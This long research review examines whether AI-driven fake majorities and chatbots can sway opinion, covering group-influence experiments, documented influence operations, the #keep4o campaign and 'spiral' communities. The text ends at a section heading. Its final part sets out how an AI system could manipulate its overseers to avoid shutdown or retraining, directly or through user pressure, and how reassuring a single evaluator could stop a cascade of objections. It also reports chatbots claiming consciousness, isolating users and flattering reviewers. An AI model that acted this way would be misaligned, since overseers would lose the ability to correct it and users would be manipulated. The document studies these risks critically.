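On factual claims, people changed their opinions fastest and most when all the agents disagreed with them. Depending on the round, the change was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations larger than when agents switched sides one by one. A lone dissenter changed opinions least. Watching the agents switch sides made people more confident by the end than facing a lone dissenter did. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence, even when the information stays the same.

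The differences were smaller and less consistent on questions of values. An artificial majority might therefore be more effective at making a false claim look true than at changing what people want.

The main result is weaker than it first appears because it measures how far opinions moved in either direction, including away from the agents' position. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, the overall difference between unanimous disagreement and gradual switching just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Three opponents can also make more arguments than one, so some of the effect may come from the extra arguments rather than the number of agents.

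Some participants became more certain of their original view. When the agents sounded repetitive, unresponsive or scripted, participants often concluded that the agents were pressuring them in a coordinated way, and resisted. Some dismissed the agents who agreed with them as "yes-men" and took the lone dissenter more seriously. Participants could also become suspicious when agents switched sides without explanation.

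An artificial supporter may increase persuasion less than an artificial doubter reduces it. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had an AI agent encourage 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. Some participants were alone with the persuader. Others listened alongside a second AI agent, Yuu, which was either persuaded halfway through or stayed doubtful to the end. Some of those with Yuu first chatted with it about everyday habits.

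People's acceptance jumped when Yuu gave in. But compared with having no companion, a persuaded Yuu made no significant difference to how much people's attitudes changed by the end. The average was about 0.27 points higher on a five-point scale after a friendly chat, and about 0.16 points lower without one. A doubtful Yuu significantly reduced the change, by 0.36 points. If this holds more widely, operators may find it easier to discourage a group than to rouse it, and agents that get to know people first may do better than strangers. But the experiment covered only one topic and measured what people said they would like to do.

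### How agents can take over a group's language

An artificial majority can influence a group even without an operator who plans it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed people with AI agents whose only goal was to score points in a game. Each group had 24 members, who all saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, members were randomly paired and each wrote one sentence describing the figure. They then saw their partner's sentence and earned more the closer the two were in meaning. The human participants were students from Chinese universities who knew that some partners might be AI.

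The researchers measured agreement by the average similarity of the members' final descriptions, where 1 would mean that all were the same.

| Share of agents | People in the group | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

With only three agents in the group, the agents mostly adapted to the people, and agreement rose. When agents made up a third or a half of the group, people adopted the agents' language more than the agents adopted theirs, but neither side changed enough for the group to agree. When agents made up 75%, the group agreed again, largely by using the agents' language. The group with few agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the one with many used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical".

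The agents were influential partly because they were copies of the same model, so their descriptions were alike from the start. They also changed their wording less from round to round than people did. For example, a player's human partners might describe the figure as a rabbit, then a dancer, then a kite, while every agent mentions triangles. Even if the player meets more people than agents, they may see "triangles" most often, which makes it a good choice. As more people adopt it, it becomes a better choice for everyone else.

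Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this explanation in groups that were one-third agents. When they told the agents to keep their own wording, agreement fell by about another 10%, and the agents had more influence on the ideas behind the final descriptions. When they used a smaller model that could not keep its wording steady, agreement rose to 0.73, and the agents had less influence.

People in the group with 75% agents agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with few agents did. In groups with fewer agents, people were less willing to adopt a phrase from a partner they believed was AI, but at 75% this reluctance disappeared. This is close to Kuran's preference falsification, since an observer who saw only the final descriptions would have thought everyone was satisfied.

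These results need repeating because, judging by the number of participants, there seems to have been only one group for each share of agents. If the group that was one-third agents contained unusually stubborn people, agreement would have fallen for that reason alone. The recovery in agreement at 75% agents is also partly built into the measure. A group of 24 has 276 possible pairs, and with 18 agents, 153 of those pairs are two agents, which were similar from the start. Only 15 are two people. The finding that people moved towards the agents doesn't depend on this, but it comes from a game that paid them for matching their partners, so they could write "triangles" to earn more money without changing their minds about anything important.

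### How large a committed minority has to be

The agents in that game were willing to adapt. Fake accounts working for an operator would probably keep pushing the same position whatever others did, making them a "committed minority". In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied such minorities among people. They recruited 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Members met in random pairs and tried to give the same name to a pictured face, earning money if they matched and losing money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on one name, the researchers added people who always used the same alternative.

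When this minority made up less than 25% of the group, it failed every time, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end. When it made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

A small increase can matter so much because the minority needs only a few early converts. Suppose people remember their last 12 partners and use whichever name most of them used. The chance that at least seven of those 12 partners used the new name is about 1 in 1,500 if 15% of the group always use it, and about 1 in 70 if 25% do. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else. If too few people switch, chance meetings bring them back to the old name before the new one can spread.

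Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% tipping point is not universal. It depends partly on how much of the past people take into account, and emotional attachment to the old way would raise it, though only slightly in their model. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), later experiments by Andreoni and colleagues showed that measurable features of a population can predict its tipping point.

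If fake accounts must make up roughly a quarter of a group to change what it thinks, an operator needs one for every three real people. A forum with 30 regular members would take 10 fakes, and one with 30,000 would take 10,000. One person with current AI tools could easily run 10 fake accounts. The fakes' posts would also have to make up a quarter of what members see, which is harder if people mostly read posts by friends.

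Groups of language models can be much easier or much harder to tip than groups of people. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 or 48 copies of a model play a similar game, in which they chose between two letters. Once the copies had settled on one letter, the researchers added committed agents, which always chose the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In one case, the population abandoned its letter without any committed agents.

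The cause was a collective bias. A single agent might choose either letter equally often at first, but after a few rounds of success and failure, the agents came to favour one. A small minority could move the group away from the less favoured letter much more easily than from the favoured one. Ashery and colleagues think this may be specific to language models, though they call for tests on people. So simulations with language models cannot yet show how many fake accounts it would take to sway a human group. They may be more informative about groups of AI agents that work together, where one or two compromised agents could sometimes change what all the others do.

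Both experiments used arbitrary names, which people and models have little reason to defend. A forum's habits, such as how rudely members speak to newcomers, are somewhat similar, because members gain by fitting in. People have much more reason to defend their views on abortion or immigration, so if a quarter of a group repeated an opposing opinion, the rest might argue with it instead of adopting it.

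### What operations have achieved so far

The best-documented attempts to use AI in this way are those reported by OpenAI, which bans accounts it links to covert influence operations and publishes what it finds. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that the people behind these operations typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. People therefore ran these operations with help from AI, and none is known to have been an autonomous swarm.

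Some covert operations tried to fake a crowd. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes "Sneer Review", whose operators had ChatGPT write both posts and the replies to them. They generated criticism of a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party, then an article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash. In another operation, "Nine-emdash Line", OpenAI found that the only replies to a post often came from the operators' other accounts. According to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), the "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts posed as Americans from varied backgrounds who objected to new data centres.

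Other operations tried to look authoritative. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that the operators of the "International Burke Institute" filled its website largely with papers copied from real academics. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* describes "Bogus Bylines", in which Iranian accounts invented seven journalists and offered their articles to real publications. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* covers "Dark Clark", a Russian operation that hired researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they worked for. "Fish Food" instead used accounts that already had followers, according to Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign*.

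| Operation | Recorded reach | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stop News (2025) | 172 followers on X and at most four reposts; 255,000 views for 50 YouTube videos | OpenAI |
| Nine-emdash Line (2025) | Little or no response to most posts | OpenAI |
| Fish Food (2026) | Between 57 and just over 150,000 views for posts from one batch | Dagens |
| Data Center Bandwagon (2026) | No sign of meaningful spread beyond its own activity | OpenAI |
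| International Burke Institute (2026) | 10,000 to 20,000 followers per Telegram channel; few views per post | Tom's Hardware |
| Bogus Bylines (2026) | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; little response to its comments | Business Today |
| Dark Clark (2026) | Public comments by politicians in several countries | CNA |

These figures are not counts of real people, since one person can watch a video several times and some followers may be fake. They also don't show whether anyone changed their mind. They do suggest that an operation's audience depends mainly on whose accounts it uses. The Fish Food posts all came from one prompt, but the account with the widest reach had more than 600,000 followers and the smallest had 827.

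The operation with the greatest recorded impact did not rely on a fake majority. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Dark Clark operators said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A local outlet confirmed one such event. A Polish news report about it then prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI compared the campaigns and found that placing false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than using fake accounts.

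Even the operators' own claims need checking. The operators of Dark Clark asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, and the internal reports for Bogus Bylines seem to have exaggerated its success. Officials who read such reports may think fake crowds are more powerful than the evidence shows.

### The sceptics' reply, and its limits

To sceptics such as Simon and Altay, this record fits the view that the main obstacle is reaching people. This was a problem before chatbots too. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter.

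Suspicion is another obstacle. When OpenAI published its first findings, Michigan Public (2024) reported that some of the few real people who responded to the posts did so to call them fake. The accounts in Nine-emdash Line were also clearly coordinated and unsophisticated. The experiments suggest that this clumsiness makes such campaigns less effective, because people who sense a script may resist it. An operator may also face a trade-off, since the similarity that made agents influential in the tangram game could expose them in a forum. The trade-off is weaker for opinions than for wording, because ten accounts can all oppose a new road while giving different reasons and writing in different styles.

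The record has gaps that make it less reassuring. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, so its reports would miss someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computers. It is also more likely to catch careless operators than careful ones. Low average reach can also hide heavy exposure in a few places. An operation that put ten convincing accounts into each of 50 small forums might reach only 1,500 people, but if the naming experiments are any guide, it could have enough accounts to change how those forums behave. There is no published evidence that anyone has done this successfully.

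### What would show that a fake majority works

A convincing experiment would use groups whose members already know each other, such as hobby forums or neighbourhood chats. Researchers could randomly assign each group to one of three conditions. Some groups would get ten AI accounts that gradually come to support a proposal, such as a new forum rule. Others would get one account that makes the same arguments equally often, and the rest would get ten accounts that never mention the proposal. If the ten supporters had more influence than the single one, the number of voices must have mattered, not just the arguments.

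Members would have to agree in advance to a study in which some accounts might be AI. That would make them more suspicious than usual and probably reduce the effect. But the players in the tangram game also knew that some partners might be AI, and the agents still influenced them.

The researchers should ask members privately what they think of the proposal and how many others they believe support it, and then count who votes for it. If the fake majority works by changing what members believe about each other, their estimates of others' support should rise even if their own opinions stay the same. The researchers should then remove the fake accounts, tell everyone about them and measure again. In the open-letter example, people would keep signing without the fake name, but a real group might reverse its decision once it learned about the fake accounts.

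Such a study would need many forums, because members of a forum influence one another. If support for the proposal typically varied between forums by 10 percentage points, detecting a shift of 5 points with the usual 80% chance would take about 63 forums in each condition. Putting ten fake accounts in each forum assigned to the fake majority would require about 630 convincing fake members, who would have to keep up their roles for weeks.

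Platforms could provide evidence sooner if, when they remove a network of fake accounts, they told researchers which communities the accounts had joined and when. If opinion shifted in those communities soon after the accounts arrived, but not in similar communities, that would be a sign of influence. However, operators probably choose communities where opinion is already moving in the direction they want, so researchers would need records from well before the accounts arrived.

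## Groups that form around an AI system

People have formed groups around AI systems. The best-documented is #keep4o, the users' campaign that got OpenAI to restore GPT-4o in August 2025. The campaign did not stop OpenAI from retiring the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, and some users were still campaigning that October. There is good evidence that people organised because of the model, but much less evidence that it did the organising itself.

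### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculated that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. Most users lost access to it at once, without notice. Users posted petitions to bring it back and repeatedly asked for its return in an online question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Within days, paying subscribers could choose it again.

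In late September, users noticed that ChatGPT was answering some emotional messages with a different model from the one they had chosen. The head of ChatGPT confirmed this and said it was a safety measure. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its newer models now had the improvements users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

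Still, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be about 800,000 people, since the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) puts the user base at about 800 million. Campaigners also objected that most of these users had free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 had a plan that included it, for instance, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

The campaigners demanded renewed access, a public apology and the release of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let others run it. They threatened to cancel their subscriptions together if OpenAI refused. In China, some users reportedly wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*.

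OpenAI removed GPT-4o anyway. The campaign continued but asked for less, according to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese news report from October 2026. In May, the #Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026) proposed that OpenAI sell access to an unchanging GPT-4o for an extra fee, with a daily limit. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least a promise not to delete them. ITHome reports that OpenAI had not replied.

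| Action | Recorded turnout |
|---|---|
| Signing the main petition, April 2025 to October 2026 | 23,930 signatures |
| Posting under #keep4o, August 2025 to March 2026 | 6,270 accounts |
| Signing a petition to release the weights, from February 2026 | 472 signatures |
| Attending a vigil at OpenAI's headquarters, 28 February 2026 | Just over 30 people |

Far fewer people attended the vigil than signed the main petition, which fits the free-rider problem. Distance also mattered, since the vigil was in San Francisco and supporters posted in 38 languages. But the second petition was as easy to sign as the main one, so effort and distance don't explain why it got fewer signatures. The main petition had started ten months earlier, and many users may have wanted to keep chatting with GPT-4o in the app and had little use for weights they could not run themselves.

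### What the posts show

Lai collected English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, 1,482 in total from 381 accounts. Two researchers read them all. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, for example as a friend, and about 13% expressed practical dependence, for example on its help with creative work. About 6% expressed both. These are shares of posts, not users, and ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts.

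Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model was linked to protest about rights. A program searched the posts for phrases about lost choice, such as "no option" or "forced", and for words such as "rights" and "consent". Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others, but they were not significantly more likely to talk of grief or betrayal. The share using rights language was 51.6% among the 31 posts with the most forceful wording, but 14.6% among the 41 with the next most forceful wording, about the same as in posts that didn't mention a loss of choice.

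Everyone in the study was already posting under the hashtag, so it can't show how likely users were to join the resistance. Campaigners nevertheless cite these figures as proof that users who lose their choice are twice as likely to do so. To learn what made people protest, researchers would have to compare the protesters with users who lost GPT-4o and said nothing. Lai presents the results as associations, since the study is observational and covers only nine days on one platform.

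The measurements are also rough. The program found only about a tenth of the posts in which human readers saw a loss of choice. Lai's examples of the two sets of search terms overlap. "Removed without consent" counts as a loss of choice and "consent" as rights language, so some of the association may come from single phrases counted as both.

Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the retired model, to sort 61,846 posts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship, 31% the style or quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% asked for continued access to GPT-4o. The sorting has been only partly checked so far, by one person who recoded a sample of 200 posts for the reasons but not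 the demands. Still, both studies suggest that the campaign was a dispute with OpenAI as well as an expression of grief.

### How scattered users became a group

People mostly talk to chatbots alone, yet GPT-4o's users came to act together. The social identity model of collective action would explain this by their shared identity, their sense of injustice and their belief that protest would work.

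Each user had a different companion (one was called Rui, another Hugh), but all of them depended on the same model, so OpenAI's decision took them away on the same day. These users could find hundreds of others in the same position by searching for a hashtag, whereas people who lose human friends usually grieve at different times.

Ridicule may have strengthened this identity, because insulting everyone who loves GPT-4o treats them as a group, even if they had not yet thought of themselves as one. One OpenAI employee wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon", and according to the campaigners, another advertised a "funeral" for it on a San Francisco beach. In Wu's data, 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to such stigma, including portrayals of users as addicted or delusional.

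Their sense of injustice came largely from how OpenAI behaved. It gave no notice in August and switched models in the middle of conversations in September. In January it gave two weeks' notice, although the campaigners say Altman had promised "plenty". In the meta-analysis by van Zomeren and colleagues, a sense of injustice predicted protest better when the grievance was sudden. The timing of the posts fits this. Their number peaked in August, peaked again at a higher level around the retirement in February, and then gradually fell.

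By January, users also had good reason to think protest would work, because it had worked in August. In August they could already address the person in charge, and 39% of the replies Lai collected went to Altman's account. Many were also paying customers. Free-riding is less of a problem for a cancellation strike than for a rent strike, because someone who subscribed mainly for GPT-4o has little reason to keep paying once it is gone, whatever the others do.

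Moving to another chatbot was less attractive. Tajfel and Turner argued that people are more likely to act as a group when they can't escape their situation as individuals. Lai suggests that many users saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so they could not take it to another company. In Wu's data, only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives. Some people did find one, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who tried to recreate the model themselves. More people may have found a replacement than the posts suggest, because those who did had less reason to keep posting.

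### Because of a model, with its help, or at its urging

People make three claims about GPT-4o, often without separating them: that users mobilised because they were attached to the model, that they used it to help them mobilise, and that its output prompted them to mobilise. The same distinctions apply to residents protesting against a town's plan to close its library. They might protest because they love the library, they might print their leaflets on its computers, or the librarian might have urged them to protest.

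The posts strongly support the first claim, since users described at length what the model had meant to them and what they wanted back. The second claim is plausible because many people use chatbots to write. But neither Lai nor Wu recorded whether AI had written any of the posts, so their data can't show how much AI helped.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez's account of "awakened" chatbots, comes closest to the third claim. Lopez wrote that GPT-4o "inspired a successful campaign" for its return, and doubted that this was just luck. But users may campaign for a model because they love it or because its replies call for a campaign, and only the second would mean that the model had mobilised them.

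The timing is evidence against the strongest version of the third claim. Most users could not talk to GPT-4o in ChatGPT while they were demanding its return in August, so it could hardly have directed them then, though it could have influenced them earlier. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants reviewed chatbots' conversations with users who seemed delusional. One noted that GPT-4o had claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me". Someone who often read messages like that might later campaign for the chatbot even if it had never mentioned a protest.

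Users had two weeks before the final retirement in which they could both protest and talk to the model. The campaigners say OpenAI had by then instructed GPT-4o to present the change as "positive, safe, and beneficial". If they are right, the protest grew even though the company had told the model to reassure people. So the third claim remains unproven, though a model could have encouraged some individuals in private.

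### Replika and Soulmate

Users had protested over chatbots before. In 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. Lai cites research in which users experienced the change as the death of their companion and accused the company of betrayal. That March, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

Replika's users had chosen an app designed for companionship, but ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, so a company may face this kind of protest even if most of its customers use the product for work. Both companies could reverse their decisions, which gave users a reason to pressure them. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users instead tried to recreate their companions on other services, while others mourned them as dead. People may be less likely to protest when there is no service left to restore.

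### People who believe their chatbot has awakened

Unlike #keep4o, whose members mostly wanted to keep a product, other communities formed around a belief about what the chatbot was. Lopez found almost no such cases from before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April. Lopez thinks the main cause was an update to GPT-4o on 27 March, though ChatGPT's new ability to remember past conversations may have contributed.

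Typically, a user announced on Reddit that their chatbot had awakened, then began posting with it. These pairs called themselves "dyads", and the chatbot wrote most of the text. They exchanged spirals and alchemical symbols, and the human often received a title such as "Flamebearer". Many promoted "Spiralism", a loose, quasi-religious set of ideas about AI consciousness. When ordinary forums removed their posts, they often started their own forums.

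Shared symbols, titles and meeting places suggest a group with its own identity, but people who use the same model may also arrive at similar ideas separately. Lopez describes users who were upset to find that others had the same insights, which they thought someone had leaked or stolen. Forum activity may exaggerate how many people took part. By July, chatbots were writing almost every comment from some accounts, and two chatbots sometimes held long conversations with each other. A newcomer could have mistaken this for a thriving community, much as they might mistake an artificial majority for a real one.

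These communities provide direct evidence for the second claim, since chatbots wrote the manifestos and the appeals for AI rights that their users posted. They also provide some evidence for the third. Lopez thinks the chatbots usually started these projects, because most of the users did not seem like people who would start one themselves. But Lopez worked mainly from public posts and found few transcripts, so it is hard to tell whether the user or the chatbot first suggested an idea.

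A commenter on Lopez's post proposed a simpler explanation, "misguided altruism", in which users post on the chatbot's behalf because they believe it is conscious and needs their help. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning that Christians believe it is true. Lopez replied that users can have good motives and still be hosts to a parasite, and that they also act from a sense of importance that the chatbot has encouraged. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Convincing users that the chatbot isn't conscious should end their campaigning if belief matters most, but if they mainly enjoy feeling important, they may look for another cause that gives them that feeling.

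*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a later study of private conversations, describes a user who showed a chatbot articles and friends' opinions that cast doubt on AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed them and convinced the user that discovering "something they have worked very hard to suppress" had put the user in danger. A person who believes this might look for allies or stop trusting anyone except the chatbot. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that some members of "spiral" communities trace their change of outlook to the period when GPT-4o was most flattering, but that nobody has yet measured the size of the effect.

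### Chatbots and extremist groups

To draw someone into an extremist group, a chatbot would have to do more than make them angry, because the person would also have to learn about the group, make contact and win its members' acceptance. It is easier to find cases in which a chatbot encouraged someone acting alone.

In one such case, a British judge in 2023 sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail to nine years for going to Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika chatbot, which had encouraged him. But he acted alone, and the chatbot did not introduce him to a group. The study of chat logs includes a user who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that they had to kill its employees as a result. This user had a political grievance and intended to commit violence, but the case is again evidence about one person.

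Both cases show that a chatbot can be involved in violent plans when there is no group, so looking only at recruitment could miss the greater danger. To show that a chatbot had recruited someone, investigators would need records showing that the person first learned of the group from the chatbot, or got its help making contact, and then joined. Finding a chatbot on a member's phone would prove little, because many people have one.

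### An ordinary consumer protest?

Much of the #keep4o campaign resembles an ordinary consumer protest. Lai compares it with #DeleteFacebook and the Reddit blackouts, in which users also objected to decisions a platform had made without them. GPT-4o's users had paid for a service and built habits and work around it before OpenAI withdrew it. The #Keep4o Community proposed an extra fee with a daily limit, a compromise that any dissatisfied customer might suggest.

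Some people had practical reasons to support the campaign. Its supporters surveyed 645 people, and 65% of the users with disabilities called GPT-4o a significant or essential aid. People who valued the model were probably more likely to answer, so the figure is weak evidence about users in general. But people who had lost a tool they relied on would have had a serious complaint, even if there were only a few of them.

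This reading doesn't require any manipulation. It also allows for strong attachment, because people value a product that comforts them at night. But it doesn't explain why people rallied around GPT-4o in particular. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day, yet the campaign took its name from GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have had more devoted customers, or the way it talked may have made people readier to defend it.

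### What data would separate the readings

OpenAI could start by comparing complaints about the models it retired that day, since it knows how many people regularly used each one and for what. If GPT-4o's users complained no more often than equally heavy users of the other models, its personality probably mattered little. A much higher complaint rate would make attachment a likelier explanation, though it would not show that GPT-4o's replies had included requests for support.

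To find out whether GPT-4o prompted users to protest, researchers would need conversations that users had agreed to share, from people who protested and from people who didn't. They could check whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned a petition. Suppose GPT-4o had suggested some kind of protest to 20% of the protesters. That would be little evidence that it influenced them if it had suggested the same to 20% of the users who didn't protest.

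Researchers could also tell a model that its developer is about to retire it, without asking for help, and count how often it suggests a protest. OpenAI may have to run this test itself on the later version of GPT-4o. Wu reports that OpenAI withdrew that version from its service for developers on 17 February 2026, and that the most recent fixed version still available dates from November 2024, before the update that Lopez blames for the wave of awakened chatbots.

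An experiment could test whether losing the choice of model leads users to protest. The next time a company replaces a popular model, it could let a random group of users switch back for a month and move the rest to the new model immediately. If both groups complained equally often and in similar terms, the loss of choice would not explain the protest. If far more of the users without a choice complained and talked about their rights, that would support Lai's explanation and extend it to users who had never posted under a hashtag.

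## Whether AI can sway the people who oversee it

Through the #keep4o campaign, users pressured OpenAI into bringing back GPT-4o. An AI system could in principle encourage such pressure on its overseers, the people who decide what happens to it, or try to persuade them directly. The clearest cases of pressure that appears to come from the public are about other subjects, such as tobacco and air pollution, where companies tried to influence officials through public comments. None of the main cases clearly shows both that AI wrote the comments and that they changed the decision. There is better evidence that AI can mislead the people who check its work, but it can do this without any plan to.

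### Who the overseers are

Some overseers work for the developer, such as the staff who test a model and the executives who approve its release. Others are outside auditors or public officials. In September 2026, for example, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI while investigating incidents involving the company and its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

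Overseers at a company are a group with shared norms about how much testing is enough and which risks justify a delay. They depend on one another's judgement because nobody can check everything. For example, an executive may read a manager's report that relies on the work of an evaluator, who may have asked an AI system to summarise thousands of test conversations. Overseers also answer to customers, investors and voters, whose opinions can change too.

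This dependence can make mistakes more likely. Suppose two reviewers each spot a serious fault 80% of the time. If they work independently, they will both miss it in 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). If they both rely on the same summary, and it leaves the fault out 20% of the time, they will both miss it in at least 20% of cases.

Reviewers may also hesitate to object alone. Suppose five evaluators have doubts about a release. The first will object without waiting for anyone else, the second will object once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on. The first objects, then the second, and soon all five have objected. If the AI system reassures only the first evaluator, nobody objects. If it talked to all five, it would not need to know which of them would object first.

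### Two routes, and why a system might use them

An AI system could influence its overseers directly, by persuading them in conversation or through the reports and summaries it writes for them. It could also influence them indirectly, through pressure from its users or from an artificial majority that looks like the public. Indirect pressure can work even on overseers who distrust everything the system writes, because they still have to deal with angry customers.

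The philosopher Nick Bostrom described both possibilities in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom listed social manipulation among the abilities that could make an AI system powerful, since the system could use it to win human supporters or to persuade its gatekeepers to let it out. The argument that a system might try this goes roughly as follows:

1. Training may give an AI system aims that its developer did not intend.
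2. Whatever those aims are, the system will usually achieve less if someone shuts it down or retrains it.
3. Its overseers can do both.
4. A system that can plan therefore has a reason to influence them.
5. If it is more persuasive than people are, it may succeed.

The argument requires the system to keep the same aim long enough to act on it, perhaps across many separate conversations, and to understand who makes decisions about it. The system doesn't have to be conscious for the argument to hold.

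Sceptics reply that nothing observed so far requires AI systems that aim to steer their overseers. Companies that want weaker rules have an obvious reason to send officials fake comments. Users protest because they miss a product, and models flatter reviewers because training rewarded answers that people liked. This is a good reason not to treat every misleading report as evidence of a plot. It is a weaker guide to what future systems will do, because a system that had begun to steer its overseers might at first look like one that was only trying to please them.

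### Generated comments before chatbots

Public consultations are a good place to look for indirect influence. An agency proposes a rule and invites comments, usually online, and officials must then judge public opinion from messages by people they have never met.

People faked millions of such comments before modern chatbots existed. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake, including comments on both sides, according to the Washington Examiner's *Broadband companies paid for millions of fake anti-net neutrality comments to FCC*. Broadband companies had paid for nearly 8.5 million of them and for half a million letters to Congress.

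The companies' campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. According to the investigation, as quoted in Common Dreams (2021), the industry had hired marketing firms to enlist real consumers with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of these firms made up the responses. The investigation also found that many of the comments gave the commission "cover" for the repeal. The comments may not have caused the repeal, since the commission had proposed it before inviting them.

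Fake comments were possible and cheap before AI, but AI could make them harder to recognise by wording each one differently. The Carolina Political Review (2025) reports that CiviClick, an American firm that organises mass emails to officials, claims legislative staff are 86% less likely to flag messages from its AI generator as form emails.

### What AI wrote, who paid and what changed

A British case shows how easily simpler software can be called AI. In 2023, the UK health department asked the public about restrictions on disposable vapes and identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that the *Guardian* called them AI bots. But the responses attributed to bots contained only multiple-choice answers, so there was no text for AI to write. All but two of these responses answered only three questions, and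 over 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions. The researchers who studied the case could not independently check the department's classification.

The department excluded these responses, and the ban went ahead. Of the remaining respondents, 79.6% supported the restrictions, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026). If all of them answered that question, counting the bots would have cut support to about 19%. The researchers think the volume and uniformity of the responses point to a coordinated campaign, but they could not find out who ran it.

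AI wrote many of the comments in a 2026 European Union consultation on tobacco rules. *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), from the French campaign group the National Committee Against Smoking, describes an investigation by Dutch journalists. They analysed more than 65,000 of about 88,000 responses and found that AI had written 22,500, mostly through a tool from Philip Morris International. Posters and emails led customers to the tool, where the company's name appeared only in small print. Users answered a few questions, and the tool wrote a first-person comment for them to submit.

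These users seem to have been real people, so the campaign was partly mobilisation, but the tool also influenced what they said. Only one of the 11 concerns it offered them favoured stricter rules, and in at least 50 cases it added arguments the user had not chosen. The Dutch advertising watchdog found that Philip Morris had developed and paid for the text generator, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Dutch Regulator Rules on PMI’s EU Consultation Campaign* (2026). Philip Morris said it was contributing to the public debate.

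The effect on the decision is still unknown. The European Commission planned to publish its proposal around the end of 2026, according to *Komise posbírala desítky tisíc návrhů, jak regulovat nikotin*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz. The report also cites an analysis by a network of think tanks, which found that more than 90% of the contributions objected to some part of the Commission's approach. If 90% of the responses the journalists analysed were critical, including all those written by AI, about 85% of the remaining responses would still be critical. Officials who only looked at which side was larger would therefore reach the same conclusion, though many of the other comments may also have come from industry campaigns.

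### The Southern California clean-air rules

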